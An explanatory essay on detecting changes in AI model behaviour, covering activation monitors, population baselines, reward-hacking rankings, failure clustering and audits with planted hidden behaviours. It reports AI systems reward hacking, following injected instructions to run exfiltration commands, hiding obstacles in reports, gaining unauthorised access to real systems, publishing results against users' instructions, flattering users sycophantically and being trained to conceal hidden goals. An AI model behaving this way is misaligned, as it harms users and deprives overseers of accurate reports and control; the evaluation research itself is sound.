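The same study contains the main evidence against relying on internal readings. Kaplan fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on only correct medical answers, and its power-seeking reading still shifted. The shift was roughly double the additional shift caused by harmful answers, yet this copy was no less aligned on self-interest. An alarm based on how far the reading had moved from the original model would therefore have gone off for harmless training. The 71% in Kaplan's table is meaningful only because he measured it relative to a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, which someone who receives a finished update doesn't have.

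The label "power-seeking" may be misleading, because the direction separates activations under two sets of instructions that can differ in style as well as in the intended trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that such vectors summarise a representation and do not fully explain the mechanism behind a behaviour.

Internal readings can also look more precise than they are. The researchers take them before the model writes anything, so random word choice doesn't affect them. When Kaplan repeated the measurements of one copy on different machines, the power-seeking reading varied by less than 1% of its full movement. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%. But when he trained a second copy on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), some readings differed by about 20% of their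 full movement, and power-seeking by 16%. A null test on one unchanged copy would not detect this variation. The 20% movement at the 25% dose is hardly larger than the difference between two training runs on the same data.

Combining several readings may solve part of the problem. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Overall, safe training moved the seven readings 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. But the pattern across the traits was different, and monitors that combined the readings raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints while missing 6.2% of dangerous ones. Kaplan reported the readings one at a time and did not test whether such a monitor would have told his copies apart.

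### A reference made from successful agent runs

Trait directions require someone to choose the traits. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) avoid this by recording an agent's activations when it succeeds and measuring any departure from them. They study "silent" failures, in which an agent stops before finishing its task, reports no error and writes a polite closing message.

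Their reference contains only runs that are known to have succeeded. At each step, just before the agent acts, they record its activations h_t. From the successful runs, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers. The distance of a new step from the reference is

z_t = √[ (1/d) × Σᵢ ((h_tᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ].

If there were only four numbers and a step differed from their means by 1, −1, 3 and 1 standard deviations, its distance would be √(12/4), or about 1.7. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps. The tester needs no example of a failure to compute the scores or to set the alarm threshold, which is a quantile of the successful runs' scores. For a 10% false alarm rate, one successful run in ten scores above the threshold.

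The main test used 660 runs of the small model Llama 3.1 8B as a customer service agent for an airline and a shop. It succeeded only 64 times. The researchers measured each method by its AUC, here the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
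| Another language model judging the transcript | 0.433 |

The activations were clearly better than the transcript's length or text. Their lead over counting the steps is less certain because the two 95% intervals overlap. In a separate set of runs without tool errors, the AUC fell to 0.624. The method also worked on wrong answers to mathematical and financial questions, though usually less well than on agents that gave up.

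An AUC of 0.787 isn't enough to rely on when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate the results for a version that combines activations, text and tool errors and catches 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it flags about 32 of the failures and 95 successful runs, so a quarter of the alarms are correct. If ten runs fail, that share drops to 6%. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

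The method is attractive for finding unforeseen failures because it does not rely on a list of known ones. But it judges individual runs of one agent and does not compare versions of a model. A new version may have different activations even when it succeeds, so its runs could all look abnormal against the old reference. Changing only the sampling temperature lowered the AUC from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference raised it to 0.814. Naagarajan and Streif warn that the reference does not remain valid when the agent changes. A developer would therefore need a new set of successful runs after each update, and any bad habit common in those runs would count as normal.

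### Who can take these readings

All these methods need access to a model's activations while it runs. Trait-space monitoring during training also needs frequent checkpoints. Developers have both for their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can record the activations of a model with published weights. Customers who use a closed model through an API cannot record its activations, and neither can outside evaluators unless the developer grants them special access, even though these groups most need an independent check on unannounced updates.

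Activations could be especially valuable in the hardest case, where a model recognises tests and deliberately behaves well during them. But neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested a model that hid a change on purpose, so it is unclear whether access to activations would reveal one.

Without access to a model's internal states, an agent's operator can still compare the text of the agent's runs with the text of successful runs, as Naagarajan and Streif did. Their text comparison had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547, barely better than chance, when an open Qwen model did. The AUC of the activation method rose slightly with the same switch, from 0.781 to 0.810.

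## Comparing a model with other models or with people

Every baseline described so far comes from one model's own past and shows whether that model has changed. A population baseline, drawn from other models or from people, shows whether the model is unusual. A model can change a great deal and still be ordinary, or be the worst on the market without having changed at all.

### Two references for a blood test

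Laboratory medicine worked out the distinction between comparing patients with other people and comparing them with their own earlier results decades ago. A blood test report usually prints a reference interval next to the result. Coskun (2024) explains in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* that laboratories traditionally take one sample each from at least 120 healthy people and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it.

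Each person's values also fluctuate around a set point of their own, and set points differ from person to person. Let CV_I be the variation within one person, CV_G the variation between people's set points and CV_A the error of the measurement, each as a percentage of the mean. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) gives the formula for an index that Eugene Harris introduced in 1974:

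index of individuality = √(CV_A² + CV_I²) / CV_G.

By the usual rule, population intervals are useful when the index is above 1.4 and much less so when it is below 0.6. The 1999 paper reports several findings at odds with this rule. One limit follows from the definitions: the index has no effect on how often a healthy newcomer's first result falls outside the interval, which is 5% in any case. It matters once the same person comes back. (Readers also have to check which way up the formula is. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, a veterinary review, recommends the inverse, so that a high number means high individuality.)

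Serum iron, for example, has a high index. Westgard QC's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* lists the serum iron of four apparently healthy people on six days. Their results ranged from 8 to 22, 9 to 27, 11 to 27 and 10 to 25 micromoles per litre. Their averages were between 14.7 and 19.5, and daily fluctuation alone would produce differences of that size. Someone's iron level last week is therefore little more useful than the population's levels for predicting their level today.

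Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, varies little within a person and a lot between people. For such a substance, doctors can compare two results from the same patient using the reference change value. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* describes its purpose as telling whether the difference is larger than biological variation and measurement noise can explain. The standard formula is

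reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²).

The √2 is there because both results vary, and 1.96 is the usual 5% threshold.

Suppose CV_I is 5%, CV_A is 2% and CV_G is 15%. The index is then 0.36 and the reference change value is 15%. If the population averages 80, its reference interval is about 55 to 105. A patient whose result rises from 65 to 90 stays well inside that interval, but the 38% rise is more than twice the reference change value, so it is unlikely to be noise.

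### Reward hacking in December 2026

AI models now have population comparisons of this kind. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs 17 benchmarks on models from many developers and publishes the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
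|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement gives only the lowest rates, which belong to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI and are "all between 0.7% and 9.5%". GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the five, so the announcement may describe an earlier round of tests than the news report does.

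If OpenAI's next version scored 8%, its failure rate would have grown tenfold. It would still fall within the range that Gray Swan presented as the best in the industry, so the comparison would give a buyer no reason to worry. The model could reach 8% by failing two of the 25 scenarios every time, and those failures might share a cause that also affects tasks outside the benchmark.

The developer could detect this rise easily. With ten attempts at each scenario, the number of hacks in 250 attempts would go from 2 to 20, a gap of about four standard errors if the attempts are independent. Even if they aren't, the developer could see from a record of each scenario which ones had gone wrong.

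The index of individuality leads to the same conclusion. If models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated measurements of one unchanged model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the index is 2/20, or 0.1. (Standard deviations in percentage points give the same index as percentages of the mean, because the mean cancels.) By the medical rule, an index this low makes a population range a poor way to notice change. But the index depends on which models are in the population. If it included only models with low rates, the standard deviation might be 3 points. The index would then be about 0.7, and a rise to 8% would look much more unusual.

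### The case for a population baseline

A population baseline can be used even when no other baseline is available. A company that wants to run a newly published open-weight model on its own servers may have no earlier version to compare it with, or none that it tested. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that such a company needs to know that "by default, [the model] has reasonable alignment built in". The company can measure how often the model reward hacks, but it needs other models' results to tell whether that rate is high for the kind of task.

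The more important reason to compare a model with other developers' models is that a stable rate can be a bad one. If the successor to Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated in about 63% of attempts, a comparison with its predecessor would show no change. A developer that had only compared its own models with one another might think all language models cheat this often. Seven models from two competitors have the lowest rates on the same scenarios, some below 5%, which shows that the failure is avoidable in a way that data about the model's own past could not.

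A low rank doesn't prove that a model is safe. In medicine, a reference interval is meant to describe healthy people, although Coskun notes that laboratories often take the data from hospital records, where it is difficult to exclude everyone who is ill. A tracker of AI models isn't designed to exclude unhealthy models, and there is no agreed definition of a healthy one. If every other model cheated in 60% of attempts, a model that cheated in 62.8% would look normal.

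Doctors diagnose disease using thresholds that are separate from the healthy range and come from data on patients. The threshold for diabetes, a fasting glucose of 126 milligrams per decilitre, is higher than the top of the healthy range. The equivalent for a model would be a maximum failure rate based on the damage the failure does. A failure rate of 0.8% may be excellent for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable for an agent that manages payments without supervision.

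A population of models also changes as developers release and withdraw them. If other companies reduce their models' cheating rates, a model that still cheats 4.1% of the time will drop in the ranking without having changed. Regular measurement helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the population. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces a monitoring platform from Concordia AI, which began publishing reports in 2025 on models from 15 developers, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. A series of such reports is useful as a baseline if it keeps each model's absolute results as well as its rank.

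### FailureScope

Comparing two models can't reveal a failure they share, but a table of results from many models can show it as a task that none of them passes. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses such a table to find the kinds of task a model is bad at. It collects results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, programming and instruction following, then keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed.

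FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. A simplified example shows why this can be more informative than grouping them by subject:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the days between two dates | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Correct a loop that runs once too often | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Write a paragraph without the letter "e" | pass | fail | pass | pass |

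The first two tasks come from different subjects, but the same models fail both, perhaps because those models count badly. The method would put the two tasks in one group. If a new model failed the date task, that would be a reason to suspect it would fail the loop task too. The grouping depends mostly on the pattern of failures, which has a weight of 0.9, while the text of a task has a weight of 0.1.

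The method found 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. To test whether the groups are useful for a new model, Saban left out each of the 18 models in turn, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small number of tasks to estimate which groups the left-out model failed most. The scores below are Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the estimated order of weaknesses is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

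| How the tester chooses tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the six benchmarks | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Tasks with the most uncertain results | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread across the failure groups | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Saban emphasises the result at 50 tasks, where the failure groups did best. That lead is fragile because their 95% interval, 0.81 ± 0.13, overlaps with those of the next two methods, and with 100 tasks they were no better than the benchmarks.

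Saban also checked whether the groups could have arisen by chance. He shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, and the groups never fitted the shuffled results as well as the real ones. But he kept the original groups each time, because searching for new ones would have taken too much computing. This makes the test weak, because those groups were found using the real results. Checking a model-diffing hypothesis on the answers that suggested it has the same flaw. The predictions for models that were left out are better evidence.

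### When every model fails

The frontier models all failed the same 836 of the 1,253 difficult tasks, and 809 of those come from two benchmarks: 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 453 of the 500 from MBPP, a set of short beginner-level programming problems. Frontier models normally do well on both, so a mistake in the prompts or the scoring is a more likely explanation than a weakness they all share.

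Saban himself found a similar problem in tests of how agents respond to attacks. Each agent received an ordinary programming job in which the attacker had hidden an instruction to send data out of the test environment. For one type of attack, a judge model classified the attack as successful in 100% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96% with GPT-5.4-mini and 73% with GPT-5.4. But the environment's log contained no network commands from any of the 210 runs. The agents had described the malicious script without running it, and the judge had counted the description as an attack.

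The judge made the opposite mistake with another type of attack, finding no successful attacks in 30 runs of Sonnet 4.6 although the log contained network commands for 30% of them. When every model appears to fail, or none does, testers should therefore check the test before drawing conclusions about the models.

Disagreement between models can also expose a faulty test. In a separate set of 363 conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time on a group of 21 tasks that four other models always passed. Saban attributes this to the harness. Had GPT-5.4 been tested alone, the result would have looked like an ordinary weakness. But all five models failed every time on the largest group, 162 tasks that were mostly the longest conversations, so comparing them can't show whether the models or the test were at fault.

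### Why related models count for less

A reference interval assumes that its members are independent, but models often aren't. One company's models tend to share much of their training data and many of their training methods, and developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers. A flaw in what the models share can appear in all of them, so agreement among five such models is closer to one observation than to five.

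FailureScope provides some evidence that models are not independent draws from one population. Saban tried to predict which groups of tasks a missing model would fail. A majority vote of the other models achieved an AUC of 0.74, while the single most similar model achieved 0.88. If the models were independent draws, the most similar one would have no such advantage. On attacks that split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps, GPT-5.4 ran the forbidden network command in 92% of runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 98%, compared with 30% for Sonnet 4.6.

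The number of independent models that a group is worth is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of models, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between members of a family. Eighteen models from six families of three, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about seven. This matters because even 18 independent models are few compared with the 120 people that a medical laboratory needs. By chance alone, an ordinary nineteenth model would have the worst result of all about 5% of the time. With seven independent models, an ordinary eighth would be the worst about 12% of the time, so coming last would be weak evidence of a defect.

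Testers can reduce the problem by giving each family equal weight and leaving the candidate's relatives out of its reference population. Saban left out only one model at a time, so the data for predicting GPT-5.4 still included GPT-5.4-nano, for example. An average of five similar models predicted the six OpenAI and Anthropic models almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.947 or higher, but did no better than chance for Yi-34B, an older open model. Saban attributes the gap to missing data for the older models. Close relatives in the data could also explain some of it, and leaving out whole families would show how much. Saban does not claim that groups built from weak models would be a suitable reference for much stronger ones.

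### People as the reference

A human baseline is also a population baseline, but people differ from models in ways that make the comparison harder. The result depends on who takes part. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, specialists in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access. A model that scored 50% would be better or worse than people depending on which group the tester recruited.

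Small groups also give imprecise results. If 12 people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 9.5 points either side. A gap of a few points between the model's score and the human average is then only weak evidence that the two differ.

People and models also need the same instructions, tools, scoring rules and number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a person with one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while a model that may keep the best of ten succeeds 97% of the time. Equal time is harder to define, because a model may write in a minute what takes a person an hour, and people get tired or lose interest if the pay is poor. A model can also start afresh on the same question ten times, but a person remembers the first attempt, so testers can't measure a person's variation as easily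 as a model's.

Even a perfect human baseline can only show how well a model performs by human standards, not whether its behaviour has changed. Suppose people invent a detail in 5% of their summaries, the reference model does so in 1%, and the candidate in 4%. The candidate still does better than people, but its rate is four times the reference model's. A human baseline also doesn't help with failures that people hardly ever have, such as calculator hacking, so the tester has to decide on other grounds how much is acceptable.

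### Starting from the population and moving to the individual

The two kinds of baseline can disagree, and a developer learns more by keeping both:

| | No shift from its own baseline | Worse than its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate among current models | 0.8% to 0.9%: no action | 0.8% to 8%: look for the cause before release |
| High rate among current models | 62% to 63%: an old problem that still needs fixing | 10% to 60%: do not release |

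But a new model has only a short history, so its own baseline may be too imprecise to use. The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, addresses this problem in sport. It tracks markers such as haemoglobin, an oxygen-carrying blood protein that many forms of doping increase. At the first test, the expected range comes from the population. Each further result moves the range towards the athlete's own level and narrows it.

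In simplified form, let μ be the population mean, τ the standard deviation between athletes and σ the standard deviation within one athlete, including measurement error. After n results with an average of x̄, the expected next result is

(μ/τ² + n × x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²),

and its variance is

σ² + 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

With no results, the formula gives the population mean. With many, it gives almost exactly the athlete's own average. Suppose the population averages 150 grams per litre, τ is 10 and σ is 5, and this athlete's results average 140:

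| Earlier results | Expected next result | 99% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 121 to 179 |
| 1 | 142.0 | 125 to 159 |
| 4 | 140.6 | 126 to 155 |
| 20 | 140.1 | 127 to 153 |

A blood reading of 165 is normal for an athlete with no earlier results, but it falls outside the expected range for an athlete whose only earlier result was 140. The range narrows mostly over the first few tests. Illness or training at altitude can also change the blood, so a result outside the range does not prove doping, and experts review the athlete's whole record.

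The same idea works for a model's failure rate. Suppose the failure rates of current models average 20%, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. A tester can represent this population as 2.5 imaginary attempts, of which 0.5 failed (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 2), and add the new model's real results to them. If the new model passes all of its first 25 attempts, its estimated failure rate is 0.5/27.5, or 1.8%, which is more sensible than the 0% calculated from its own results alone. With 2 failures in 250 attempts, the estimate is 1.0% instead of 0.8%, so the population has little effect once there are this many real attempts.

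The same calculation gives the alarm threshold. More than half of the models in such a population would fail at least three of 25 attempts, so three failures by an unknown model are little reason for alarm. But after 25 attempts without a failure, an unchanged model would fail three or more of the next 25 only about 4% of the time, so a tester who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would raise the alarm at three failures. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so repeated attempts at one scenario would count for less.

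The passport assumes σ describes the normal variation of one person. A new version of a model is different by design, so the tester has to choose what σ, or its equivalent for a rate, should include. If it covers only the noise of an unchanged model, the range shows whether the new version differs from the old one. If it also covers the usual differences between consecutive releases, the range shows whether this release changed more than usual. A developer would need many releases to estimate those differences well.

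Another difficulty is that if an athlete was already doping at the first test, the doped level counts as normal in their personal range. The same problem affects the baseline of a model that cheated from its first version. The population range offers some protection at the start, but its influence fades as the athlete's or model's own results accumulate. Developers who use this method therefore still need an absolute limit that stays fixed however long a model has behaved badly.

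## Whether a fixed suite can reveal a failure it was not written for

An absolute limit works only for a failure that somebody measures. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed suite can also reveal failures that nobody wrote a task or a scorer for. Some hold that it catches only known problems when they return. РБК-Україна, summarising OpenAI's account of December 2026, reports that repeated tests cover only known risks and selected environments, and OpenAI wrote in July that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Others argue that a broad suite produces much more than scores, and that if testers keep full records of what each model did, an unfamiliar failure may leave traces in tasks meant for something else.

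Fixed suites catch known failures. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety document for two models released in November 2026. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what they refuse.

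### What scores can't show

A test on scores is a rule that turns the scores from n runs into "alarm" or "no alarm". Suppose a new behaviour leaves the distribution of scores on every task exactly as it was. The n scores then follow the same distribution for both models, so

P(alarm for the candidate) = P(alarm for an unchanged model).

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag this candidate 5% of the time, however many runs the tester makes. More runs don't help because they only reduce noise, and here there is no signal to detect.

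Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, each requiring an agent to prepare a sales summary from raw data, and the instructions forbid the agent to open a colleague's finished report. The scorer checks only whether the figures are right. Each model attempts each task ten times, and the candidate model copies the figures from the forbidden report in 60 of its 500 runs.

| Record | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
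| Runs with correct figures | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Runs in which the agent refused | 10 | 10 |
| Average number of tool calls | 14.0 | 12.9 |
| Runs that opened the forbidden report | 0 | 60 |

If the pass rates also match task by task, no analysis of the first row can find the change.

### What a fuller record adds

The number of tool calls does show that something has changed. If it has a standard deviation of 4 from run to run, a gap of 1.1 between two sets of 500 runs is more than four standard errors. But a developer could easily mistake the change for greater efficiency, because the count shows that the model took fewer steps but not which steps it took.

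The last row of the table doesn't have to depend on a tester who already suspects the colleague's report, because software can list every tool, file and network address that the reference used and flag anything new in the candidate's runs. To learn how often an unchanged model would trigger a flag, the tester can build the list from nine runs of each task and check the tenth against it. A person would still need to interpret each flag, since a new file may be a good source.

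Other parts of the record help reveal other failures. Refusal counts show when a model has become too cautious, and reply lengths showed that GPT-4 had changed how it answered questions about prime numbers. Full transcripts are the most useful because testers can score them again when they learn what to look for. Kaplan advises practitioners to keep every reply for this reason, and later rescored his own stored replies with a judge that used a seven-point scale. Testers often have these logs already. Anthropic, for example, describes an agent evaluation harness as software that records all the steps before it grades the output.

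However, transcripts reveal failures only if someone reads them. Anthropic went back through the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This supports keeping rich records, but it does not show that they help detect failures nobody has thought of, because another company's incident prompted the search.

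### One behaviour out of seven

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the suite's self-interest score revealed a failure that the overall score did not. The run used 282 prompts made from 47 questions about seven kinds of behaviour. The harmfully trained Qwen's self-interest score fell by 18 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 30. Its overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4.

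If seven behaviours count equally and one falls by 18 points while the others don't change, the average falls by only 18/7, or about 2.6 points. This matches Kaplan's overall figure partly by coincidence, because acceptance of oversight also fell, by about 16 points, though that result was borderline. With equal weights, the other five behaviours would have had to rise by about 3 points on average to produce that overall figure.

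Testers who look at all seven scores need a stricter threshold for each, which is 0.7% with the Bonferroni correction. The fall in self-interest had a p-value of about 0.2%, judging from the width of its interval, so it would have met that threshold, but the fall in oversight would not. When Kaplan repeated the test with new questions, the self-interest shift was smaller, at 12 points. He expected some shrinkage because he had picked the behaviour for its large first result.

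This is the best evidence in Kaplan's work for a broad suite. The training data concerned medicine, yet it changed the model's answers to questions about its own resources and autonomy. Failures sometimes occur together, so a test for one can give warning of another. Richter and colleagues saw something similar when harmless training made Llama more toxic. Kaplan also cites a 2025 study in which Zanbaghi and colleagues detected "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, from changes in their answers to a fixed set of questions.

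But failures don't always occur together. Kaplan notes that when MacDiarmid and others gave their reward-hacking model further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It would have passed a suite of chat questions, and better records of its chat replies might not have helped. Kaplan himself accepts that no test can detect a change in a disposition that none of its questions probes.

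### How much zero failures proves

Even a suite with the right task and the right scorer can miss a failure because it is rare. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Runs | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

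Testers more often face the reverse problem, in which they have seen no failures and want to know how high the rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, so

highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day would produce 30,000 failures daily. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure.

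The scorer's misses weaken the result further. If the scorer recognises only a share s of the failures, zero flags in n results rules out only failure rates above 3/(s × n). The model that judged medical advice for Kaplan recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful, so with that scorer 1,000 clean results would rule out only rates above 0.39%. If the scorer doesn't recognise a failure at all, s is zero and clean results put no limit on its rate, which agrees with the argument about unchanged scores.

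The number of distinct tasks matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose a tester draws 100 tasks at random from real use and runs each ten times. The 1,000 runs put a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for those 100 tasks. But if a failure happens only in a situation that makes up 1 in 500 real tasks, there is an 82% chance that the suite doesn't contain that situation, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that chance. For situations outside the suite, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 1,000, so the tester can rule out a failure only if the situation that triggers it makes up more than about 3% of use.

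### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why nobody stopped the release.

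Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that it felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the tests and the user trial, and launched the model.

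None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so good scores were no evidence that it was absent. The user trial was misleading because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that a new training reward based on the same kind of ratings helped to cause the problem. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so a trial that counts approval will tend to favour a sycophantic model, and sycophancy probably raised the model's score in this one.

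The people who read GPT-4o's replies came closest to catching its sycophancy, which supports the argument for keeping raw outputs. But the failure wasn't really unforeseen. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, though that work had not yet become part of the release process. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block launches based on human judgement even when user trials look good.

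### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's other admitted miss involved a long-running model, to which it paused internal access, and is a better example of a suite that had gone out of date. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also took actions its users had not authorised. In one case, it was told to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission, and the model published them.

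According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. A suite written for models that stop doesn't need tasks long enough to show what happens when a model keeps trying. Some of the failures also appeared only over a whole session, where each step looked acceptable but the outcome was not. Scoring single actions would have missed those failures, even with complete logs.

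Improvement on the tests that OpenAI wrote from these incidents went along with safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay is good evidence about the kinds of failure already seen but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones, because OpenAI chose the situations knowing that the model had misbehaved in them.

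A critic would also object to OpenAI calling these failures "novel". The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, replied that everything was going as people worried about AI had predicted. If so, someone could have written the tests in advance. A suite can lack a test for a failure because nobody imagined the failure or because nobody got round to including it. Both of OpenAI's cases look more like the second, so better lists of failures to test for would have helped. It is much harder to tell from published incidents how often failures occur that no one had imagined.

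### Dividing the work between methods

OpenAI's answer is to stop expecting one method to do everything. In December 2026, OpenAI described three approaches, and each has a gap that another is supposed to cover:

| Approach | What it is for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Tracking known failures from one model to the next | Covers only known risks in chosen environments |
| Observation in training and use | Seeing behaviour across a wider range of tasks | Needs a monitor that recognises the problem, and some failures happen before anyone stops them |
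| Auditing agents | Provoking failures that ordinary use rarely produces | Doesn't show how often they occur in use |

The fixed tests now cover agents that bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI is extending them to more kinds of deployment and to longer interactions. The division of labour is sensible, and both the GPT-4o and the long-running cases fit it, since people noticed those failures by using the models. Accepting it means accepting most of the argument that a fixed suite catches only regressions. But the division rests on treating a fixed suite as a list of scored tasks. Evaluators who keep the full transcripts of those tasks can also search them for differences, so they can use part of the second approach before release.

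Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) focuses more on improving the tests themselves. Anthropic points out that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on tests that somebody built. Refusal rates, for example, can mislead. According to Business Standard's report on the paper, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals, although a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. A judge model can make a similar mistake, such as passing a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

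Anthropic's second objection is to tests with a single prompt. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. No single question looks harmful, but over the conversation it becomes clear that the user is preparing a romance scam. Another AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

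Using a simulated user widens the range of failures a suite can reveal, but it makes the suite less fixed, because the simulated user adapts to each model as an auditing agent does. Testers also have to keep conversations the same length, because a candidate whose conversations ran longer would look less safe even if its individual replies were no worse. For example, if each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with five replies has a 9.6% chance of failing and one with ten replies has an 18.3% chance.

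### Planting failures to see who finds them

An experiment could settle much of this. One team would train copies of a model, some with a hidden failure and some on harmless data, without telling anyone which was which. A second team would freeze its suite beforehand, then look for the failures using four methods with the same budget: scores alone, scores with full records, model diffing, and auditing agents. The teams would then count the failures each method found and the clean copies it wrongly flagged.

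Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to testing this, in *AuditBench*. They released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess when asked. They built an investigator agent and gave it different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts for the model under investigation, which suggests that variety matters more than most fixed suites allow for. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made models harder to audit.

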